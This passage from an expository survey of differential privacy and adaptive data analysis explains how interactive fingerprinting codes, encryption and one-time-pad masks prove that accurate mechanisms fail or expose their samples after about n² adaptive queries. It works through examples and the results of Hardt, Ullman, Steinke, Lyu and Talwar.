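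The two averages rarely differ much on these queries. For each query the code picks a bias, then gives every point a 1 with that probability, independently, so both averages are taken over tosses of the same coin. As long as at least 500 sample points remain hidden, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the two averages are within 1/6 of each other on at least 99% of the queries in a round, except with negligible probability. The mechanism's error adds at most 1/12, and setting the recovered points to 0 adds at most another 1/12. On these queries the answer is therefore within 1/3 of the average over the hidden sample points, so if those points all have the same bit, the rounded answer matches it.

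On the other 1%, an answer that is accurate for the distribution may violate the marking assumption, and an ordinary tracing algorithm could fail. Hardt and Ullman used a robust code from Bun and colleagues, which still finds a pirate when a small constant fraction of positions violate the assumption. The recovery stops early because violations become too frequent when only a few hidden points are left. For example, if two points remain and the bias is 0.7, both have a 0 in 9% of cases, although the true average is about 0.7.

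### The last query

Suppose first that the analyst has recovered the whole sample. The analyst tosses a coin to choose which of two queries to ask. One is 0 everywhere, and the other is 0 on the recovered points and 1 on all others. Their true answers are 0 and at least 0.9995. A natural mechanism receives n zeros in both cases, so its answer has the same distribution for either query. No number is within 0.49 of both true answers, so the mechanism fails at least half the time. Even a mechanism that inferred from the earlier queries that its sample was exposed would do no better, because nothing it receives depends on the coin.

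With 500 sample points still hidden, the mechanism would receive 500 ones and could tell the two queries apart. Hardt and Ullman avoid this by making the ones rare. They choose a random set of N/500 points, and the second query is 1 only on the points in it that the analyst hasn't recovered. The set contains none of the 500 hidden points with probability about (1 − 1/500)^500, or 37%. In that case the mechanism again receives only zeros, while the true answer is about 1/500. No answer is within 1/2000 of both 0 and the truth, so the mechanism fails with probability at least about 18%. This contradicts the requirement that an accurate mechanism's failure probability tend to zero as n grows.

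This version rules out only natural mechanisms accurate to within 1/2000. It leaves open whether a mechanism with a more ordinary tolerance, such as α = 0.1, could answer more than n³ queries.

### One continuous code

Running a new code for every sample point is wasteful, because answers from one round also contain evidence about points that the analyst exposes later. A television series is a better model than the film, because the company can watch the pirated broadcast as it goes out. Once the company traces a pirate, it cancels that subscription, so the remaining pirates lose that copy and can no longer rely on a sacrificed member. Laarhoven and colleagues adapted Tardos's code to this setting and showed that it can catch all c pirates with a length still of order c², up to a logarithm.

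Steinke and Ullman recognized that the analyst needs such an object, which they call an interactive fingerprinting code. They constructed one that closely resembles the code of Laarhoven and colleagues but has a new proof and stronger guarantees. The construction is easier to describe with queries that take the values −1 and +1, which only changes the scale. Every point starts with a score of 0. Apart from one addition that deals with accuracy on the distribution, each query then works as follows.

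1. The analyst draws a bias p between 0 and 1, with probability density 1/(π·√(p(1−p))).
2. Each point i independently gets a mark c_i, which is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.
3. The analyst asks the query whose value at point i is c_i, or 0 if the analyst has already accused that point, and rounds the mechanism's answer to a = +1 or a = −1.
4. The analyst adds a·φ(c_i) to the score of every point, where φ(+1) = √((1−p)/p) and φ(−1) = −√(p/(1−p)).
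5. The analyst accuses every point whose score is above a threshold σ.

The function φ rescales the marks to have mean 0 and variance 1. Without it, points outside the sample would build up scores by agreeing with the majority. When p = 0.9, for example, most points have the mark +1 and the answer will usually be +1 too, so agreement is weak evidence that a point is in the sample. With the rescaling, a mark of +1 is worth 1/3 and a mark of −1 is worth −3. If the answer is +1, nine points in ten gain 1/3 and the tenth loses 3, so the average is zero. If the answer is −1, the rare points that agree with it gain 3 each.

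To draw p, one can pick an angle uniformly between 0° and 90° and square its sine. This puts p below 0.1 or above 0.9 in 41% of draws, compared with 20% for a uniform choice of p. Such lopsided queries are hard to answer without looking at the data. A mechanism that always answered 0 would reveal nothing about the data and would be nearly right when p is close to one half, but it would be badly wrong on a lopsided query. Steinke and Ullman keep p away from 0 and 1 by a distance of order 1/n, because a single mark could otherwise have an enormous value.

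### Where n² comes from

A natural mechanism never receives the marks of a point outside the sample, so we can treat those marks as drawn after the answers are fixed. Each query then adds a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1 to the point's score, whatever the answer was. The score is therefore a random walk, and after ℓ queries its size is typically about √ℓ.

The sample points are different because the answers depend on their marks. Let g(p) be the expected rounded answer when the bias is p, given the conversation so far. A pattern of marks on the sample has probability p^u·(1−p)^v, where u is the number of +1s and v the number of −1s. Differentiating this with respect to p multiplies it by u/p − v/(1−p), which is the same as Σφ(c_i)/√(p(1−p)). It follows that

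E[ a·Σ φ(c_i) ] = g′(p)·√(p(1−p)),

where the sum runs over the sample points. The left side is the expected gain in their combined score from a query with bias p. Steinke and Ullman prove this identity with Fourier analysis.

The next step explains the odd-looking density for p. Averaging over p cancels the square root and leaves

∫ g′(p)/π dp = (g(1) − g(0))/π.

At p = 1 all marks are +1, so by the marking assumption the answer is +1, and likewise it is −1 at p = 0. The combined score therefore rises by an average of 2/π (about 0.64) per query, whatever rule the mechanism uses for p between 0 and 1. After ℓ queries the average score of a sample point is about 0.64·ℓ/n.

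This property would fail if p were chosen uniformly, because pirates could output +1 whenever at least one of them has a +1. Their expected output would rise from −1 to +1 almost entirely at values of p near 1/n, where √(p(1−p)) is small. The combined gain would fall to about 1.8/√n per query, and tracing them would take about n³ queries.

For the analyst, 0.64·ℓ/n has to exceed √ℓ by a comfortable margin. The first quantity grows faster, and it overtakes the second at ℓ = (π²/4)·n², or about 2.5·n². With n = 100 and no accusations yet, the scores look like this:

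| Queries | Typical size of an outsider's score | Average score of a sample point | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 64 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 637 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6,366 | 6.4 |

A ratio of 2 is not enough when there are 200,000 points to consider, since several thousand outsiders would score higher than the average sample point by luck alone. The chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by t standard deviations is at most e^(−t²/2). Setting t = √(2·ln(N/ε)) keeps the expected number of outsiders above t√ℓ at the end below ε. The sample points' average reaches this level after

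ℓ = (π²/2)·n²·ln(N/ε)

queries. This rough calculation gives the same constant, π²/2, that Laarhoven and colleagues report for the best version of Tardos's code with a large coalition. For n = 100, N = 200,000 and ε = 1/1000 it comes to about 943,000 queries, with a threshold of about 6,000. If the analyst instead ran a new code of that length for each of the 100 sample points, the total would be 94 million.

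So far this covers only the average sample point, but the analyst has to catch all of them. The mechanism can choose whose score rises, but not how fast the total rises. Suppose it always reports the mark of one particular sample point. That point's score rises by 0.64 per query and passes the threshold of 6,000 after about 9,400 queries. The analyst then accuses the point, and its later marks never reach the mechanism, which has to move on to another point. A hundred such steps take 943,000 queries. If the mechanism instead spreads the gains evenly, nearly all the points pass the threshold at about the same time, again after about 943,000 queries. In general, an accused point's score stays near σ, because from then on it moves like the score of a point outside the sample. The total therefore can't rise much above n·σ, but it has to keep rising as long as the answers obey the marking assumption.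 Eventually the mechanism runs out of unaccused sample points and its answers start to fail.

Steinke and Ullman also removed the logarithm of N by letting the analyst wrongly accuse up to one point in a thousand. With n = 100, the analyst may accuse as many as 200 outsiders alongside the 100 sample points, so most of the accused could be innocent. A film company couldn't accept this, but the analyst can, because the analyst uses accusations only to set queries to 0 on the accused points. Doing that to 300 points out of 200,000 changes the true average by at most 0.0015. With a fixed rate of false accusations, the threshold no longer depends on N, and the number of queries is of order n².

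The Gaussian method is natural and stays accurate for about n² queries, so no attack on natural mechanisms can succeed with substantially fewer. Steinke and Ullman describe the same boundary as a sharp threshold for privacy. A mechanism can be both accurate and differentially private below about n² adaptive queries, but above that number an accurate mechanism reveals essentially its whole dataset. For natural mechanisms, this holds without any cryptographic assumption.

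### Queries that are the same everywhere

The calculation assumed that the answers obey the marking assumption on the sample. Hardt and Ullman could justify this only while at least 500 sample points remained hidden. The interactive code has to work down to the last hidden point, when the sample's marks give little information about the distribution.

Steinke and Ullman solve the problem by mixing in constant queries, in which all N points have the same mark, +1 or −1 with equal probability. At least three quarters of their queries are constant. On a constant query, the hidden sample points and the distribution agree almost perfectly, however few hidden points are left, so an accurate mechanism has to answer with the shared mark.

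On an ordinary query, accuracy doesn't require the mechanism to follow its sample. If three points are left and all have −1, the true average may still be +0.5, and the best answer would round to +1. But a natural mechanism also receives three −1s on a constant query, and it can't distinguish the two cases. If it tends to go against unanimous marks, it will also do so on constant queries, which are much more common, and give wrong answers there. To be accurate on the distribution, it must therefore follow its sample on most ordinary queries as well. Constant queries don't change any scores, since everyone has the same mark. They only make the attack take longer, about four times as long if they make up three quarters of all queries.

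The same device also handles mechanisms that are often wrong. If the mechanism may miss a fraction β of the queries by any amount, the analyst raises the share of constant queries to 3/4 + β/2, so that occasional violations on ordinary queries would entail many more errors on constant ones. This works for every β below one half, whereas the earlier robust code of Bun and colleagues tolerated errors in 1/75 of the positions. The number of queries grows in proportion to n²/(1/2 − β)⁴, so allowing errors on a quarter of the queries multiplies it by 16. One half is a natural limit, because a mechanism with no data can get half of the constant queries right by tossing a coin.

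Including constant queries means the attack no longer needs a special last query. Once the analyst has accused every sample point, each further query is 0 on the whole sample. The true answer to a constant query is still close to +1 or −1, with equal probability, so the mechanism can only guess which.

This makes the result much stronger than the cubic one, which concerned errors of 1/2000. Steinke and Ullman state theirs for an error of 0.99 on a scale from −1 to +1. On that scale, a mechanism that ignores its data and always answers 0 has an error of at most 1. After on the order of n² queries, no natural mechanism can be relied on to do even slightly better than that on a fixed majority of the queries.

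The constants in the proof are large. For n = 100 and β = 0, the published settings give a threshold of about 5 million and a total of roughly 40 billion queries, or 4 million times n². Steinke and Ullman wanted the right dependence on n and did not try to keep these numbers small. The score calculation suggests that a few million queries would be enough.

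## 2014–2015: encryption that defeats every efficient mechanism

The attack described so far recovers the sample only from natural mechanisms. Any other mechanism could run the query's circuit on all N = 2000n possible data points and report the exact average of their marks. To stop this, the analyst needs queries that a mechanism can evaluate on its sample but not elsewhere. Hardt and Ullman built such queries from private-key encryption, and Steinke and Ullman used the same construction.

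### A key in every data point

Before anyone draws the sample, the analyst generates N secret keys sk_1, …, sk_N. Data point i is the pair (i, sk_i), and the distribution is uniform over these N pairs. The mechanism receives a sample of n pairs. The analyst knows all N keys because it chose the distribution, an advantage that later work removes. Each query then works as follows.

1. The fingerprinting code supplies a mark c_i for every point i.
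2. The analyst encrypts each mark under that point's own key, which gives N ciphertexts ct_i = Enc(sk_i, c_i).
3. The analyst sends a circuit that contains the whole list of ciphertexts. On input (i, sk), the circuit outputs Dec(sk, ct_i), or 0 if the analyst has already accused point i.
4. The mechanism answers, and the code uses the rounded answer to update its accusations.

At a real data point (i, sk_i), decryption returns the mark c_i, so the query has the same values and the same average as it would without encryption. A mechanism that reports sample averages can run the circuit on its n points without treating encryption as a special case. For a point outside the sample, the mechanism has the ciphertext but not the key. If it runs the circuit with a guessed key, the output reveals nothing about the mark.

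Private multiplicative weights can no longer benefit from the small number of points, because the points are now scattered among 2^d possible strings and the mechanism has access only to the n in its sample.

### Three points, two of them in the sample

We can build a small example with the simple encryption in the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Foundations of Data Privacy Lecture 8* (2015), which proves a related result about privacy. Each key is the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches it into a long string of bits. The first bit masks the point's mark in the first query, the second bit masks its mark in the second, and so on. A mask bit of 1 flips the mark, and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

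Suppose there are three data points, and the sample consists of points 1 and 2. One query might look like this:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask bit from the key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit that appears in the query | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mechanism receives the bottom row and has the keys for points 1 and 2, so it can compute their mask bits and recover both marks. For point 3 it receives a 1, so the mark is the opposite of the mask bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict that mask bit noticeably better than a coin toss. The true average could be 2/3 or 1, and the mechanism has to answer from its two sample points, as a natural mechanism would.

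Now suppose the analyst has worked out that the sample consists of points 1 and 2. The next query is 0 at both, and the analyst tosses a coin to choose the mark at point 3. The true average is either 0 or 1/3, the mechanism can't determine which, and no answer is within 0.1 of both. With 2000n points instead of three, the two possible averages are almost 1 apart.

A mechanism with unlimited time could find the missing key for point 3 by trying every key and keeping the one whose marks best match those of points 1 and 2. In Steinke and Ullman's attack, at least three quarters of the queries have the same mark at every point, so the correct key would produce matching marks on most queries, while a wrong key would match only about half the time. Encryption hides the marks from efficient mechanisms only because this search would take them too long.

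### Why an efficient mechanism might as well be natural

Encryption doesn't make a mechanism strictly natural. A mechanism could, for example, use the last digit of a ciphertext from outside its sample as random noise. Its answer would then depend on a part of the query that a natural mechanism never receives. The proof only requires that no efficient test can detect a relationship between the answers and the marks outside the sample.

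To show this, Hardt and Ullman compare the real attack with an idealized one in which every ciphertext for a point outside the sample encrypts 0, whatever the point's mark. The mechanism then receives nothing that depends on those marks, so the results on fingerprinting codes apply directly.

Steinke and Ullman's version of the comparison counts consistent answers. An answer is consistent if, after rounding, it equals the mark of at least one of the N points. If a mechanism is accurate on at least a 1 − β fraction of the queries with probability 1/2, then in the real attack its answers are consistent on at least that fraction with probability about 1/2. In the idealized attack, the fingerprinting code makes this probability negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c.

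If the mechanism is efficient, a codebreaker can use this difference to break the encryption. Suppose an encryption service holds N keys that the codebreaker doesn't know. The codebreaker can submit messages, each with the number of the key to use. The service either encrypts every message as requested or always encrypts 0 instead, and the codebreaker has to find out which. The codebreaker proceeds as follows.

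1. Choose n random point numbers as the sample, generate new keys for them, and give these points to the mechanism.
2. Play the analyst's part. Encrypt the marks of the sample points with the new keys, and have the service encrypt all the others.
3. Count the consistent answers. If their share is at least 1 − β, guess that the service encrypts the real messages. Otherwise, guess that it encrypts zeros.

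When the service encrypts the real messages, the mechanism faces exactly the conditions of the real attack, so the codebreaker is right about half the time. When the service encrypts zeros, the mechanism faces the idealized attack, so the codebreaker is almost always right. If the two cases are equally likely, the codebreaker succeeds about 75% of the time, whereas secure encryption would limit every efficient codebreaker to barely more than 50%.

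The codebreaker's own steps take polynomial time, so if the mechanism is efficient, the whole procedure runs in polynomial time. The argument uses the mechanism's efficiency only here.

The proof needs a fairly strong form of security. The encryption must stay secure when the codebreaker can choose new messages after seeing old ciphertexts, because the marks in later queries depend on earlier answers. It must also be secure for many keys at once, which follows from security for a single key. To show this, one replaces the ciphertexts of the outside points with encryptions of 0, one point at a time. Each replacement changes the codebreaker's success rate by a negligible amount, and the sum of at most 2000n such changes is still negligible.

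### The two theorems

Hardt and Ullman proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient mechanism with n data points is accurate to within 1/2000 for n^(3+o(1)) adaptively chosen queries. The o(1) term tends to zero as n grows and absorbs the logarithmic factors in the length of the fingerprinting code.

Steinke and Ullman's theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and uses queries with values between −1 and +1. For every β below 1/2, there is a number of queries ℓ, of order n²/(1/2 − β)⁴, for which no efficient mechanism can guarantee, with probability at least 1/2, that at least a fraction 1 − β of its ℓ answers are within 0.99 of the truth.

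For constant β this is O(n²), with no logarithmic factor. The Gaussian method reaches n² up to logarithmic factors, so it is within those factors of the proven limit for efficient mechanisms. Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient mechanism for arbitrary adaptive queries "may as well be differentially private", because giving up privacy would not let it answer substantially more queries in the worst case.

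The same analyst algorithm defeats every efficient mechanism. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* points out that the limit therefore holds even if the mechanism's designer knows that algorithm in advance, but not the random keys.

### How long the keys must be

The d bits of a data point must hold both its number and its key, which leaves d − ⌈log2 N⌉ bits for the key. With n = 10,000 there are 20 million data points, so the number takes 25 bits. A 128-bit key, a common length in practice, brings d to 153, so records of 20 bytes are long enough for the attack.

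However, hardness requires keys long enough that d grows faster than log n. If d is only C·log2 n for some constant C, the domain has 2^d = n^C points, which is polynomial in n. An efficient mechanism could then try every key or run private multiplicative weights over the entire domain.

How fast the dimension d must grow with n depends on the cryptographic assumption. If one-way functions exist, the encryption is guaranteed to resist only attackers whose running time is polynomial in the key length. To cover mechanisms that run in time polynomial in n, the proofs take n to be at most polynomial in d. This means d must grow at least like some fixed power of n, although that power can be as small as n^0.01.

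Assuming that exponentially hard one-way functions exist removes this restriction. Inverting such a function takes time exponential in the length of its input, so a key of (log n)·(log log n) bits, for instance, takes more than polynomial time in n to break. The theorems then apply whenever d grows faster than log n. Hardt and Ullman describe this assumption as stronger but standard.

The stronger assumption also gives a stronger lower bound on running time. Dwork and colleagues summarize the lower bounds as showing that any algorithm that answers more than about n² adaptive queries needs time exponential in d. On that reading, a better algorithm could improve on the slow method's running time of roughly 2^d only by lowering the constant in the exponent.

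### An efficient analyst is enough

The attacking analyst only has to generate keys, encrypt marks and keep scores. Each query requires 2000n encryptions, and the whole attack needs on the order of n³. For n = 100 and a few million queries, that is roughly 10^12 encryptions, which is large but feasible.

Limiting analysts to polynomial time doesn't help an efficient mechanism, because an analyst who holds keys that the mechanism lacks can defeat it without having more computing power. Any stronger guarantee for efficient mechanisms therefore has to come from restricting something else, such as what the analyst knows about the distribution.

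### From pirate decoders to private data

Cryptographers had already combined fingerprinting codes with encryption to protect broadcasts. Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced traitor tracing in 1994. In a traitor-tracing scheme, every subscriber has a different key that can decrypt the broadcast. If some subscribers combine their keys to build a pirate decoder, the broadcaster can identify at least one of those keys by feeding the decoder test ciphertexts and examining its output.

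In *On the Complexity of Differentially Private Data Release*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2009) applied this idea to databases. They considered a curator who publishes a single summary of a database, from which anyone can estimate the answer to every query in some large family. Suppose the records are subscribers' keys, and each possible ciphertext has a query for the share of records that decrypt it to 1. The answer is 100% for a genuine encryption of 1 and 0% for a genuine encryption of 0. Anyone with an accurate summary can therefore decrypt the broadcast, so the summary is a pirate decoder. The tracing algorithm can use it to identify a key, which is somebody's record.

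The number of queries in this argument depends on the length of the ciphertexts. The best scheme available to Dwork and colleagues had ciphertexts of about √n bits, which gave a family of about 2^√n queries. If the scheme's cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient curator can publish a private and accurate summary for that family, although a curator with exponential time can.

Ullman (2012), in *Answering n^{2+o(1)} Counting Queries with Differential Privacy is Hard*, showed that if one-way functions exist, no efficient differentially private mechanism can answer n^(2+o(1)) arbitrary queries to within 0.49, even if it receives all of them at once. Answering accurately is therefore hard even for a private mechanism that only answers the queries it receives and doesn't have to prepare for all 2^√n, which is more than any efficient analyst could ask.

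A published summary always decodes a given ciphertext in the same way, but a mechanism can let each answer depend on the other queries. Many tracing schemes fail against such a decoder, so Ullman needed one that doesn't. Earlier work on the problem had also allowed for decoders that shut down when they detect tracing. Ullman observed that a mechanism can't do that, since it has to give accurate answers, so he could use a simpler scheme that encrypts the bits of a fingerprinting code separately for each subscriber. Hardt and Ullman's attack repeats essentially this scheme in every round.

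Ullman's proof only has to expose one record. With n keys in the database, the tracing algorithm must name some particular record with probability of about 1/n or more. If we remove that record, differential privacy implies that the algorithm still names it with the same probability, up to a constant factor. This contradicts the requirement that a tracing algorithm almost never name a key that the decoder doesn't contain.

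This reasoning doesn't apply to mechanisms that aren't designed to preserve privacy. As Hardt and Ullman note, Ullman's result left open the possibility that an efficient mechanism could answer exponentially many adaptive queries accurately by some other method. To rule this out, they needed an analyst who recovers nearly the whole sample.

### What the answers reveal about the sample

The same attack shows how much an accurate mechanism reveals about its sample. Suppose the analyst chooses 2n data points and the mechanism receives a random half of them as its sample. Hardt and Ullman call the mechanism blatantly non-private if, after the queries, the analyst can name the points in the sample with at most n/100 errors. Accuracy here means closeness to the sample average, the usual goal in work on privacy.

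Steinke and Ullman proved that if one-way functions exist, every efficient mechanism that answers on the order of n² adaptive queries to within 1/1000 is blatantly non-private. Hardt and Ullman had shown this for about n³ queries.

Because the analyst sets each query to 0 on the accused points, the sample average moves towards 0 as the accusations accumulate. To compensate, the analyst multiplies every answer by n/(n − t), where t is the number of points accused so far. This also magnifies the mechanism's errors, so the analyst stops after accusing 499 of every 500 points. Until then the factor is at most 500, so an error of 1/1000 grows to at most 1/2, which is small enough for the rounding to work.

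With n = 10,000, the analyst gets a list of about 9,980 points. Except with negligible probability, at most one is not in the sample. Guessing at random would get about half the list wrong.

The encryption thus extends the sharp threshold for privacy at about n² adaptive queries from natural mechanisms to all efficient ones.

### Is the cryptographic assumption necessary?

If one-way functions did not exist, the encryption in this attack would not exist either. But the failure of this one attack would not imply that an efficient mechanism exists for more than n² queries. There seems to be no known theorem that derives such a mechanism for adaptive queries from the absence of one-way functions.

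The closest result, from Dwork and colleagues in 2009, concerns the curator who publishes a single summary. They proved that if a distribution of databases is hard to summarize privately, even when the summary may be wrong on a small share of the queries, then a form of traitor tracing exists. In their construction, the broadcaster's master key is a random database, and each subscriber's key is a small random part of it. Each part is large enough to have nearly the same averages as the whole, and a subscriber decrypts messages by estimating those averages. The hardness of private data release is therefore almost equivalent to the existence of traitor tracing. But this equivalence doesn't cover a mechanism that keeps the data and answers queries one by one.

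If P equalled NP, which is a stronger hypothesis than the absence of one-way functions, computers could quickly approximate sums with exponentially many terms, by a result on approximate counting that Larry Stockmeyer published in 1983. Private multiplicative weights is slow only because it needs such sums, so it would then run in polynomial time and answer far more than n² queries whenever d is well below n². An unconditional proof that efficient mechanisms are limited to about n² queries at those values of d would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. It remains open what efficient mechanisms could do if P ≠ NP but one-way functions did not exist.

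## 2014–2025: what unlimited computing power buys as the data's dimension grows

The attack on efficient mechanisms relies on encryption, which a mechanism with unlimited time can break by trying every key. Hardt and Ullman pointed out in 2014 that the analyst can prevent this by using longer keys. Each data point contains its own key, so longer keys increase the data's dimension, d. The benefit of unlimited computing power therefore depends on d.

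### An encryption that no computer can break

The one-time pad masks each bit of a message with a key bit, as in the three-point example above. The key bits in that example came from a pseudorandom generator, but those in a one-time pad are truly random, and the analyst uses each only once.

Suppose point 3 is outside the sample, and its bits in the first three queries appear as 1, 0, 1. The mechanism can try all eight possible keys. Key 000 gives the marks 1, 0, 1, key 010 gives 1, 1, 1, and each of the eight possible sequences of marks comes from exactly one key. If the sample points all had the marks 1, 1, 1, key 010 would make point 3 match them. But some key would do this whatever point 3's real marks were, so the search gives no information about them. If a 128-bit seed were stretched over 1,000 queries instead, at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000 possible sequences would fit, so a match would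 be strong evidence.

The analyst can't save key bits by reusing them. If the same bit masked a point's marks in two queries, comparing the masked bits would reveal to the mechanism whether the marks agree.

In the full attack there are again N = 2000n data points. Point i is the pair (i, m_i), where m_i is a string of random bits, one for each of the k queries. If c_ij is the mark of point i in query j, the query is

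q_j(i, y) = y_j ⊕ m_ij ⊕ c_ij,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. At the real data point, y equals m_i, so the masks cancel and the mark remains. The query's circuit contains only the combined bit m_ij ⊕ c_ij. A mechanism that evaluated the query over the entire domain would find that half of all strings y give 1 and half give 0 for each i, whatever the marks are.

*The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (Nissim, Smith and colleagues, 2018) explains why this attack defeats every mechanism. Any mechanism M can be placed inside a natural mechanism, which receives only the n marks of its sample points. This outer mechanism generates masks for all N points and attaches them to its sample. For each query, it gives M a complete circuit, with the correct masked marks for the sample points and random bits for the others, and returns M's answer. M receives exactly the same distribution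 of inputs as in the real attack, so it fails as often as the natural mechanism around it. Unlike the corresponding proof for efficient mechanisms, this proof requires neither a codebreaker nor an assumption that the encryption is secure.

The masks need one bit per query, and the interactive fingerprinting code uses on the order of n² queries, so each data point must hold about n² bits. Its own number adds only about log2(2000n) bits. Steinke and Ullman conclude that no mechanism, whatever its computing power, can accurately answer O(n²) adaptive queries on data of dimension O(n²). This holds even if the mechanism may make errors as large and frequent as those allowed in their theorem for efficient mechanisms. Hardt and Ullman's earlier version had n^(3+o(1)) in place of n² for both the number of queries and the dimension.

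Their privacy result carries over too. At this dimension, even an unbounded mechanism that accurately answers O(n²) adaptive queries is blatantly non-private.

Private multiplicative weights, the slow method, loses its advantage when the dimension d is as large as the number of queries, because its limit of about d/α² corrections then allows a correction on every query.

### Between the two old limits

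If a data point has fewer than n² bits, the masks run out after about d queries, and the attack proves only that n must be at least of order √d. Separately, n must be at least of order log k, even for queries fixed in advance. The slow method needs the product of these two bounds, n ≈ √d·log k for constant α, and for years nobody knew whether a better mechanism could work with n closer to their sum.

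Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, proved that the product is necessary. For constant α, their construction divides the population into m equal groups, and each record consists of a group number and d bits, written as +1 or −1. Each group has its own unknown average for each bit. For every bit, the analyst asks 2^m queries, one for each assignment of plus or minus signs to the groups. A query's value on a record is the bit times the sign of the record's group. There are k = d·2^m queries in total, so m is of order log k if k is much larger than d.

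Accurate answers to all these queries reveal the averages of nearly all the groups. To see this, suppose that someone writes down an estimate for each group that fits all 2^m answers for a bit. One of the queries has a plus for every group whose estimate is too high and a minus for every group whose estimate is too low. In that query the errors add up instead of cancelling, yet the total is still within about 2α of the truth. The average error per group is therefore at most about 2α. The mechanism has in effect estimated d averages in each of m groups, with only about n/m sample points per group. By the √d limit, each group needs at least about √d points, which gives

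n ≥ m·√d ≈ √d·log k.

That last step only works if the analyst is adaptive. If all the queries came in one batch, a mechanism could answer them from about log k of its sample points and never use the others. Lyu and Talwar prevent this with random masks that hide the d bits of each record. The queries of round r unmask only bit r. After each round, the analyst updates a score for every possible data point, which measures how well the answers match that point. Once a point's score passes a threshold, all later queries are constant on it, so its remaining bits stay hidden from the mechanism, which has to rely on other points. If the mechanism is accurate, the sample's total score must end up of order d, but no single point can score much more than √d/m, so the sample must contain at least m·√d points.

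One mask bit per record now covers all 2^m queries in a round, whereas Steinke and Ullman's attack needs a new bit for each query. Records of only d bits can therefore support an attack with far more than d queries.

Lyu and Talwar also needed a new way to prove that the total score is large. The proof for the interactive fingerprinting code integrates the slope of the mechanism's expected answer over the bias p, so the result depends only on the values at p = 0 and p = 1. Lyu and Talwar replace p with a vector θ that has one coordinate for each bit in each group, and within a group they give a point x a probability proportional to exp(θ·x). The total score is then the divergence, which is the sum of the slopes in all coordinates. By the divergence theorem, its integral over a region of vectors θ depends only on the values at the region's boundary. There the distribution leans strongly in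 the direction of θ, so accurate answers must lean the same way, and the total score must be large. The divergence theorem works for regions of other shapes, such as a ball, while older proofs required a box because they treated each coordinate separately.

For constant α, the theorem implies that no mechanism can answer more than exp(C·n/√d) adaptive queries, for some constant C. The slow method answers exp(c·n/√d) for a smaller constant c, so exp(n/√d) is the limit up to the constant in the exponent. This limit requires no cryptographic assumption, provided that k is much larger than d and the domain is much larger than log k. Bassily and colleagues had left open whether a weaker kind of stability than differential privacy could do better. Lyu and Talwar's result implies that it can't, apart from constants, when a mechanism must handle arbitrary queries and distributions.

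The dependence on α is less settled. If the answers must be close to both the sample averages and the true averages, the lower bound is √d·(log k)/α³ up to a factor of log(1/α), which matches the slow method. If they only have to be close to the true averages, as in the game at the start, Lyu and Talwar can prove only √d·(log k)/α², up to the same factor. The best known mechanisms all give answers that are close to both. But another mechanism might, for instance, split its data into parts, combine them in some elaborate way, and give answers that are accurate for the population but differ from the averages of its whole sample. Lyu and Talwar leave open whether such a mechanism could reduce the sample size needed by a factor of 1/α.

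### Three ranges of dimension

The table shows how many adaptive queries a mechanism can answer for constant α, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimension | Efficient mechanisms | Unbounded mechanisms | Example with n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d up to about log n | exponentially many | exponentially many | d = 10: no limit for either |
| d between log n and n² | n² | exp(n/√d) | d = 10,000: 10^12 against about 10^4,343 |
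| d above n² | n² | n² | d = 10^13: 10^12 for both |

In the top row, a million points are spread over only 1,024 possible values when d = 10. The sample average is then within about 1.6 percentage points of the truth on average, even for the worst yes/no query, so it doesn't matter how the analyst chooses queries. The limit for efficient mechanisms assumes that one-way functions exist in the middle row, but it needs no assumption in the bottom row because no mechanism, efficient or not, can do better there. Cohen and colleagues give a similar account of what was known in 2026, with n² as the limit for all mechanisms unless the domain is small enough relative to the sample.

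The middle row has the largest gap. With n = 1,000,000 and d = 10,000, n/√d is 10,000, and e^10,000 is about 10^4,343. No analyst could ask that many questions, so in practice an unbounded mechanism would never reach its limit, whereas an efficient one has no guarantee beyond about a trillion questions. But the slow method has to add up 2^10,000 weights, or about 10^3,010, for each query. At 10^18 weights per second, this would take about 10^2,992 seconds, compared with the less than 10^18 seconds that the universe has existed.

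These figures treat α as a constant of about 1, which favors the slow method. For α = 0.1, the formula n = √d·(log k)/α³ gives log k = 10, or about 22,000 queries, while the fast Gaussian method's formula gives 100 million. With ten million data points, the slow method again answers more queries, about 10^43 compared with 10^10.

Logarithmic factors also blur the boundary at d = n². For a million points, that boundary is d = 10^12, but exp(n/√d) already falls to n² when d is about 1.3 billion.

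Hardt and Ullman's example of high-dimensional data is the genome-wide association study, a search for genetic differences between people with and without a disease. Such studies often cover millions of positions in the genome but only hundreds of patients, because the disease may be rare. Hardt and Ullman add that the number of positions is growing quickly, while the number of patients is not. With 500 patients, n² is 250,000, so a dimension in the millions falls in the bottom row, where more computing power would not improve the worst-case guarantee. The cubic version of the theorem would have needed about 125 million bits per patient. A study with 100,000 patients would fall in the middle row, because n² would be 10 billion.

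The theorem shows only that each mechanism fails on some distribution of that dimension, so a particular genetic study won't necessarily go wrong after n² queries. The distribution in the proof consists of long random masks, which real genomes don't resemble. The analyst in the proof also knows all the masks, and researchers don't yet know whether unbounded mechanisms face the same limit against an analyst without such secret knowledge.

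### Keeping overfitting queries out of reach

So far a mechanism only has to answer correctly, so it may reveal its entire sample as long as it still gives good answers afterwards. This could be a problem if the analyst, or someone else who reads the answers, later analyzes the same data by other means. Nissim and colleagues therefore study a stronger property, post hoc generalization. An algorithm has this property with parameters ε and δ if, except with probability δ, nobody who sees its output can find a query whose sample average differs from the true average by more than ε. Such queries nearly always exist, but the output must not help anyone find them.

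Differentially private algorithms have this property, and so do algorithms with short outputs. Nissim and colleagues note that all general-purpose methods known in 2018 relied on it in their proofs. They showed that a mechanism that has the property and is also accurate to within α needs

n ≈ √k/α²

data points, up to logarithmic factors, if the dimension is slightly more than k. The Gaussian method achieves this. Nissim and colleagues also proved the same bound for efficient mechanisms at much lower dimensions, by replacing the masks with the output of a pseudorandom generator.

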